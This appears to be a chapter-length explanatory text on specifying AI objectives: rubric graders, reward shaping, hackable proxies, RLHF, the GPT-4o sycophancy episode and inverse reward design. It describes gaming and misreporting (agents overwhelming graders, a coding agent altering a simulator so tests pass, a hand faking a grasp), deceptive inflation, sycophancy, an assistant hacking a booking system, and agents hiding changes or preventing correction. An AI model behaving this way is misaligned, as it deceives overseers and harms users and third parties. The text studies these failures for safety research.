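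To see what else the policy learns, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same language model with a cheap grader and with a stronger, more expensive one, then had three leading AI models check the credits each grader gave. On medical answers from before training, the cheap grader wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria and the stronger one 4.8 percent. During training with the cheap grader, the share of newly earned credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A common grading mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

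The stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The gains were mostly on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these criteria encouraged longer answers with more claims.

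The grader is also part of the specification. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the AI grader changes the trained policy even if the rubric stays the same. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI grader and led it to pass failed attempts. Grading can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a grading cost of about $12 for 50 training steps, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, though the experts' time probably cost more.

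Developers can also write principles that apply to every prompt. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its choices become training data for a reward model. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's published Model Spec both describe how a model should behave across many kinds of request and which considerations take priority when they conflict. A general principle can cover a situation that no rubric anticipated, but it leaves more to interpretation. Two graders are more likely to agree on whether an answer mentions an ambulance than on whether it is honest.

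*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining tests for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

### Rewarding outcomes or judging actions

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls it "human prejudgement" when a rater scores an action without seeing its consequences, for example by judging a cake from its recipe. A reward is grounded if it comes from the consequences. Human feedback can therefore be grounded too, as when a user eats the cake and reports that it was tasty.

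Rewarding outcomes lets a system discover methods that a rater would have rejected. An expert scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might have marked down Move 37, but the program learned from who won the game. Silver and Sutton argue that judging actions before seeing their results usually limits performance, because an agent can't learn better strategies that its raters undervalue.

A developer who rewards outcomes gives up control over the method. A sales agent rewarded for revenue gets the same reward for a sale made with a false promise as for an honest one, unless refunds and complaints also count. The result may also arrive late and have other causes, such as higher demand every December. And the agent has to act before anyone can measure the outcome, so it may have to cause harm to learn that an action is harmful.

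If an overseer judges each action instead, they can reject the false promise before a customer hears it. When this approval is the only reward, training does not favour plans to produce effects that the overseer neither foresaw nor wanted. But the agent is then limited by the overseer's understanding, and it may learn actions that merely look good. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that, unlike Silver and Sutton, the DeepMind researchers working on a training method called MONA treat effective strategies that people don't understand as something to avoid.

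Judging the steps can also provide information that the outcome lacks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written rules into programs that could check a model's decision and the reasons it gave. When only the outcome earned a reward, the reward reached its limit within a few training steps, which left little to learn from because nearly identical scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In mathematics, a rubric can likewise penalise a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer.

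The choice of training signal depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Outcomes are a good source of reward in a simulator or a disposable copy of a program, where the agent can fail and start again. Before an agent deletes the only copy of a database or sends a payment, someone needs to judge the action itself.

### Rewarding intermediate steps

A reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps helped, which is why the brick-stacking arm needed shaping rewards. For coding agents, a similar method estimates the value of an intermediate point by running the task to the end from there many times and averaging the results. *Before the Rollout Ends* describes this as impractical for long tasks because each estimate needs so many extra runs.

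A bonus for partial progress can be worth more than completing the task. Suppose a delivery robot must travel from a depot to a gate, then from the gate to a customer. Each leg takes one step, and the robot has 100 steps. A delivery earns 10 and ends the attempt. To encourage progress, the designer adds 1 every time the robot arrives at the gate. The robot earns 11 if it goes directly to the customer, but it can earn 50 by shuttling between the depot and the gate until it runs out of steps.

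Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a way to prevent this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This works like height on a hill: the robot earns a bonus for climbing and pays it back when it comes down. Let the potential be 1 at the gate and 0 at the depot and the customer, and let γ be 1.

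| Move or route | With the simple bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to gate | +1 | +1 |
| Gate back to depot | 0 | −1 |
| Gate to customer, bonus only | 0 | −1 |
| Whole delivery, including the 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 round trips to the gate | 50 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens with discounting. If γ is 0.9, the robot gains 0.9 on the way to the gate and loses 1 on the way back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the round trip still adds up to zero.

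Along any route, the robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of 0, these rewards add up to minus the potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the best policy as it was, but the robot still gets an early reward for reaching the gate. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the environment that rules this out. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), some kinds of knowledge about how the environment works are not enough to make other forms safe.

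The boat that circled the lagoon had the same problem as the shuttling robot. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points it earned for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based.

Such bonuses are common. In 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues found shaping rewards for habits such as staying near the centre of the lane. The reward in one paper penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none clearly separated the shaping from the true reward. They advise designers to define the two separately and report both totals. Even potential-based shaping preserves only the reward the designer started with, so if the delivery reward doesn't account for broken parcels, the shaped version won't either.

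### When two rewards can conflict

Potential-based shaping is safe because the shaped and original rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of safety is rare. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some switch between policies raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and the set of available policies. When that set contains all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions at random, every pair is hackable unless at least one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, as a constant reward does, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

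The cleaning robot's reward for only the attic and the bedroom was unhackable when the robot made a fixed choice for each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, and the robot always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its average score is 0.9, and the average value to the owner is 1.9. If the robot switches to always cleaning only the attic, the score rises to 1 and the value falls to 1.

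The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy that stays in the set when its action probabilities all vary slightly, in any combination. Language models choose their words by probability, so considering only those that score well would not avoid the problem.

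Finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, are different. For any reward function on a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is another that is unhackable with it, does not give every policy the same value and ranks the policies differently from the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A set of two policies always fails this condition. If neither reward function values the two policies equally, the functions must either agree on which is better or conflict.

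A designer still has to find a suitable proxy, and a small change in what the owner values can make that proxy hackable. Suppose the robot makes fixed choices again and earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), while the owner values the kitchen (3) more than the other two rooms together (2.5).

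### Combining measurements with user feedback

Since a fixed proxy is so likely to be hackable, a developer might plan to change it during training. Alibaba's Qwen Team, which trains coding agents, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy becomes more capable. Silver and Sutton propose a way to automate these changes.

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function. It receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines measured signals into one number that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", this number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For help with learning Spanish, it might be based on the user's exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. If a fitness agent kept recommending late-night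 walks and the user complained of tiredness, the network could give more weight to sleep and less to steps. The agent learns to raise the measured signals, while the reward function changes to raise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from experience.

Byrnes objects that a capable agent could game every signal in this design. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It could raise sleep duration by drugging the user, or exam results by bribing the examiner. It could also get better user feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user.

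He finds the proposal vague, but reads it as a search for the best weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. His main objection is that a better way of choosing weights would not help if every possible set would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from these agents.

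Byrnes also quotes a podcast in which Silver gives a partial answer. Silver suggests that if a system began to cause distress, it would receive that feedback and change its combination of signals. He adds that he does not claim to have the answers and that much more research is needed.

The disagreement depends on whether the feedback arrives in time and whether the agent can control it. A user who dislikes a fitness app's suggestions can ignore them and complain. Byrnes accepts that developers can go on finding faults, switching agents off and correcting their rewards for some time. His objection is about agents capable enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees for a changing proxy also depend on whether the agent can prevent correction. Byrnes argues from examples and doesn't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous. But Silver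 and Sutton's sketch has no mechanism to stop an agent from influencing the feedback that is supposed to correct it.

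## Learning the objective from limited human feedback

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't write a formula for the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. Developers show people pairs of behaviours, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the policy to score well under the reward model. For a robot the pairs are short videos, and for a language model they are usually two answers to the same question.

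The proxy is learned from human feedback, which covers only a tiny part of what a system does. People also judge by what they can see or what pleases them, so their judgements may not match what they would choose if they knew everything. Collecting more judgements covers more of what the system does but may not correct these errors.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the usual reward or game score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and then chose the better clip, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. An equal judgement counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers left out the pairs people couldn't compare.

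The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and these numbers add up to the clip's total, R. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into a prediction:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

Suppose clip A shows a robot almost completing a backflip and has a total of 2, while clip B shows it falling over and has a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

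At first the reward model's numbers are arbitrary. To improve them, the training algorithm calculates a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when the person chose B. The algorithm then adjusts the network to minimize the sum of the penalties, so a vote for B tends to raise B's total and lower A's. Because the network scores a clip based on what happens in it, it can also score clips that nobody has judged.

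People sometimes press the wrong button. If the model scores A 10 points higher than B and someone chooses B by mistake, the penalty is about 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 0.05, so the penalty for a single answer never exceeds 3.

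The algorithm then trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's prediction as the reward at each step. As the agent trains, people compare clips of its new behaviour and the algorithm refits the reward model to their choices, which changes what the agent learns next.

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. In that time, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

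On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons the agent couldn't get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores. People tended to favour any progress towards passing one, which in effect gave the agent a shaping reward.

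Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when giving scores. On the robotics tasks, reward models also learned better from comparisons, even when the scores were exact, probably because the scores varied so much in size.

### Choosing the most informative questions

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the reward model could already predict it. Developers who can collect only 900 answers should therefore avoid questions whose answers the model can already predict.

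Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Here are three illustrative pairs, with each model's predicted probability that a person will prefer clip A.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Value of asking |
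|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flip and a fall | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Low, since all three expect A to win |
| Two nearly identical flips | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Low, since all three expect a toss-up |
| A high flip with a bad landing and a low flip with a good one | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | High, since the answer will count against at least one model |

A simpler method that asks about whichever pair has a prediction closest to 0.5 would choose the nearly identical flips. The models all predict close to 0.5 for that pair because the flips are so similar, so another answer would do little to improve the models.

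Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They suggest that a better method would estimate the value of information, meaning how much an answer is likely to improve the agent's behavior.

The value of an answer can differ a good deal from the amount of disagreement. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route worth 10, or another that is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. Without asking, the robot should take the known route and get 10. If it asks first, it can take the other route whenever that is worth 14, and it gets 12 on average, so the answer is worth 2. Now suppose the uncertain route is worth either 9 or −3. The disagreement is just as wide, but the robot should take the known route in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing.

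Disagreement is also a poor guide to omitted attributes. If no clip has shown a vase, all three models may agree because they all ignore vases. A developer with a list of what matters can add pairs by hand, such as two deliveries that take the same time, one of which scratches the wall. The answers show whether people care about the scratch. Pairs in which the delivery without the scratch is slower show how much speed people would give up to avoid it.

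Christiano and colleagues learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a while just to work out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### When people judge too few cases

The 900 pairs for the backflip contained at most an hour of footage, compared with 70 hours of experience. A reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and the sample can easily miss rare events. If a robot breaks something in one clip in a thousand, 900 random pairs will contain about two breakages on average, with roughly a one in six chance of containing none.

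A sample can also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly. This sometimes produced an agent that, in the table-tennis game Pong, avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. As the policy changed, it reached situations those clips didn't cover, and training pushed it towards whatever the reward model overrated there.

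To fix this, the researchers spread the questions over the whole of training. They asked more often at the start, because an agent trained on a poor early reward model can learn habits that are hard to undo. Each time the number of training steps doubled, they asked about half as often.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task, and there is little evidence on how many are enough. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reran the method with 350 comparisons, with the goal of doing as many backflips as possible in 8 seconds. The agent did one. This suggests that the 900 comparisons in the original experiment weren't far more than it needed, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that 350 is too few in general.

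Developers can reduce all of these errors by asking people more questions, choosing those questions better, and spreading them over training. They can also limit how hard they train the policy against a reward model, which a later section covers.

### When people judge what they can see

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand was learning to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators answered honestly, but they couldn't judge depth from that angle, and another thousand comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

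Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs-up. Dragan points out that this feedback doesn't reflect the other diner's loss.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works out what RLHF rewards in such cases. Let J be the average true value of a policy's behaviour and J_obs the average value that evaluators infer from what they see. The gap between them has two parts. E⁺ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the result, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. So

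J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the evaluators' judgements raises J_obs. The developer wants this to happen through improvements in J, but training can also raise E⁺ or lower E⁻. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot might see only part of the house. The figures are illustrative averages over many jobs.

| What the robot does | J | E⁺ | E⁻ | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans thoroughly and leaves no record | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
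| Hides most of the mess | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Cleans less and stops to photograph every room | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Hiding the mess and taking photographs both look better to the owner than thorough cleaning, but are actually worse. Hiding the mess is deceptive inflation, in which a policy raises J_obs while increasing how much the owner overestimates the result. Taking photographs is overjustification, in which a policy reduces how much the owner underestimates the result but makes the true result worse, here because the robot spends time proving that it has cleaned instead of cleaning.

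*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification compared with the second (Theorem 4.5). The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluators, and the definition doesn't require the system to intend it.

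There is some experimental evidence that this happens with language models. Dragan describes a study in which researchers trained a model on human feedback even though they knew the correct reward for its tasks. The evaluators' ratings rose while true performance fell, because the model's outputs had become harder to evaluate.

A developer facing this problem should spend money on helping evaluators see more of what the system did before paying for more evaluations. The owner of the cleaning robot needs to look under the rug now and then, and the person rating the booking assistant needs a record of what it changed on the restaurant's computer.

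### When people reward what pleases them: GPT-4o

Even an evaluator who sees everything may reward the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

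OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this explanation in a blog post with the same title. OpenAI also said that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

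Adding a useful signal can have this result. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Training still favours honesty when ratings have a weight of 0.2, but it favours flattery when the weight is 0.4, even though both signals are calculated as before. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

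OpenAI's published Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. The usual evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up rates, which the new reward had just trained the model to raise, much as the actuaries' evaluation of health software used the same proxy as the software. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

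OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. The failure of the checks is better documented than the cause of the behaviour. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed remains uncertain.

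### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers evaluators who can see everything and never make a mistake. It gives a lower bound on how many answers they would have to give before a developer could safely hand the resulting proxy to a very capable agent.

In their model, a designer's true reward function gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brings that outcome about. The designer conveys some information about these values, and the agent derives a proxy from it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is already fixed by then, so nobody can adjust it to suit what the agent has learned.

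Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between two values, each based on a different kind of ignorance. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average result for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. Such an agent can do little good or harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there. This value corresponds to the designer's situation before deploying any AI. The second, the primordial value, is the best average result from pursuing an arbitrary reward. They expect it to be much lower, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable to satisfy a reward that has nothing to do with what people want.

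Theorem 1 says how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent's average result is to reach that threshold:

information in bits ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the attainability. For any outcome, this is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome of all. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b:

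D = V log₂(V ÷ b) + (1 − V) log₂[(1 − V) ÷ (1 − b)].

V is the safety threshold. The baseline term, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results that go with it.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Dividing by one millionth gives 2.33 million bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million answers. If people answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits and the minimum rises to about 3.3 million.

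A simplified version of the proof shows what the two factors mean. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one in a hundred outcomes is safe. The agent will find that it can reach only one group, and it will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy is uninformative, this outcome has a 1 percent chance of being safe. To raise that chance to 50 percent for one group, the designer must supply at least 2.33 bits. But the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group the agent will be able to reach, so every group needs at least 2.33 bits on average.

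D is therefore related to how hard it is to identify one safe outcome, and 1 ÷ p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer needs in a contingency plan. The number of contingencies affects the bound much more than D does. Making the baseline term a hundred times smaller raises D only from 2.33 to 5.6 bits, while making attainability a hundred times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred.

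Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Many power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many others to list in advance. Each outcome is a long record of future events that might take terabytes to specify, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

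Collecting 2.3 million answers would take about 2,600 hours at four seconds each, based on the three to five seconds that contractors took to compare clips for Christiano and colleagues. A company could easily pay for that. At an attainability of one in a billion, it would take 2.6 million hours, so Marklund and colleagues' pessimism about feedback depends on attainability being very low. Meeting the bound also wouldn't make a proxy safe, because the answers might contain the required amount of information but not about the things that matter.

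### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to delete one customer's records would reveal nothing about deleting another's. Reward models are useful because the values of outcomes are in fact related. Hopper's evaluators never compared most of its movements, but the reward model still scored them well enough for Hopper to learn a backflip.

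Marklund and colleagues partly address this in Theorem 2, which divides the outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same value, so judging one reveals the value of all the others in that cell, but nothing about other cells. The bound has the same form as before, except that p becomes the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the average chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in it.

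They argue that this doesn't help much. If similar outcomes are about equally attainable, the agent can reach either everything in a cell or nothing in it. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound stays at 2.33 million bits.

The bound depends heavily on that step. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that the agent can reach at least one of them is then 63 percent, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. Neither extreme is realistic, and the answer could lie almost anywhere between them. It depends on whether the things people care about correspond to broad categories that an agent can nearly always satisfy. Many seem to. For example, an agent can deliver a parcel in countless ways that leave the vase standing, and the designer needn't list them. The grid is a harder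 case, since whether a new set of safety limits is acceptable may depend on details that a broad category would miss.

The theorems also assume that the designer's values are independent of what turns out to be attainable. This seems doubtful in ordinary life, where much of what people value already exists and an agent can preserve it by leaving it alone.

Developers can avoid the assumption of a fixed objective more easily than the others. If people keep giving feedback while they watch the agent, they can concentrate on outcomes it can actually reach, and most of the contingency plan becomes unnecessary. The Pong experiment showed this benefit on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues propose continual learning of preferences as a solution, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of, but they haven't yet analysed it. Continual learning would have to catch a bad plan before it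 did damage, and Byrnes's objection to adjustable rewards would still apply if the agent could influence the feedback.

Finally, the agent in the model understands its environment perfectly and finds the best possible policy for its proxy, which no current system does. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent under suitable constraints can do better than the contemporary value, even with a poor proxy. They leave open what happens when a system's training stops early and its parameters then stay fixed, as with most AI systems in use. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, although some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were.

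The theorems are therefore most useful as a warning about combining a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes with an agent far more capable than its designer. Developers can't use them to reliably estimate how many comparisons to collect.

### What pretrained models already know

The designer may not have to supply most of this information. Before any human feedback, developers pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people want, fear and regret. The 2.33 million bits in the example are about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel.

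Marklund and colleagues name several researchers who doubt that misaligned AI is likely to be catastrophic. One is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who in a 2024 talk attacked what she calls the "dumb superintelligence" myth, the idea that a machine could outwit humanity yet not understand what a person meant by a request. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further, arguing in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that it will be easy to instil human values in AI systems.

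Experiments support the claim about knowledge, at least in simple cases. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that language models tended to agree with human judgement when one choice was clearly right. In ambiguous cases most models were uncertain, though a few large commercial ones shared clear preferences. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested whether models with only pretraining can make moral judgements without human labels. On three benchmarks, their method, which looks for a set of answers that fit together, outperformed both the same kind of models without it and models trained as chatbots.

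Dragan accepts this and says it has changed what she worries about. Ten years ago she feared that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about the cards. Gemini, Google's language model, now knows that the owner probably does. But developers still train systems to score well on a reward model, not to pursue what the systems know about people's wishes, and the two can differ. In her example, a coding agent gets good feedback whenever people accept its changes. It may then learn to get changes accepted, including subtly faulty ones, even though it knows its users don't want faulty code.

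Knowing what people want could even make this worse. Dragan points out that an agent that wrongly believes people want a large number of code changes has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people can notice and correct it. An agent that knows they would object can score higher by hiding the changes.

Nate Soares makes the same distinction in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a reply to Belrose and Pope. He writes that nobody disputed that AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. According to Pope, it argued that human values are easy for a network to learn, internalise and connect to its decisions, so an AI system that gradually becomes more capable should acquire good values before it can destroy civilisation.

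Pope and Soares disagree about what a system learns from reward. When a user presses thumbs-up after good advice, training could strengthen a tendency to help the user or a tendency to say whatever gets a thumbs-up. Both fit the data. Pope's argument implies that helping the user is easier to learn for a network that already understands people. Soares expects the two tendencies to lead to different behavior once a system is in new circumstances and has abilities that it lacked in training.

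The GPT-4o case counts somewhat against Pope. The model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which flattery is a common concept, yet a modest change to its rewards still made it flatter users. But OpenAI corrected the fault within days, and a fault that people notice at once is a poor guide to what a much more capable system would do. There is also evidence that pretraining has lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted later training and drifted back towards the tendencies they had learned from text. That would be reassuring if those tendencies were good, but it would also make bad ones harder to remove.

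Developers could ask a pretrained model what people want and train on its answers. AI graders that apply written principles already do something like this, and Dragan calls the idea really promising. In 2024, though, she found that the answers weren't stable enough to rely on. She asked a model whether, if making people truly happy were very costly, it would instead make them think they were happy. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model said no because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes.

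## Treating the stated objective as evidence of the intended one

A system can treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what people want, just as a reward model treats human comparisons. The designer chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so it is good evidence only about those situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method based on this observation. The system starts from the designer's reward and the environment they designed it for, and infers which true objectives would explain the choice. Where several objectives explain it equally well, the system can act cautiously or ask.

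### Inferring the objective behind a reward

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot comes across lava once it is in use.

The method describes a route by its features, φ, such as the number of steps and the number of cells of each terrain. A reward function is a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ. Let w̃ be the proxy weights that Alice wrote and w* the weights that measure what she wants. The method assumes that

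P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average features of the routes the robot takes on the training map when it follows w̃. In other words, Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her true standards. The number β measures her skill as a designer. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best proxy available.

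Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w).

The prior P(w) is how plausible those weights were before Alice wrote anything. Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ) for the behaviour each possible proxy would have produced on the training map.

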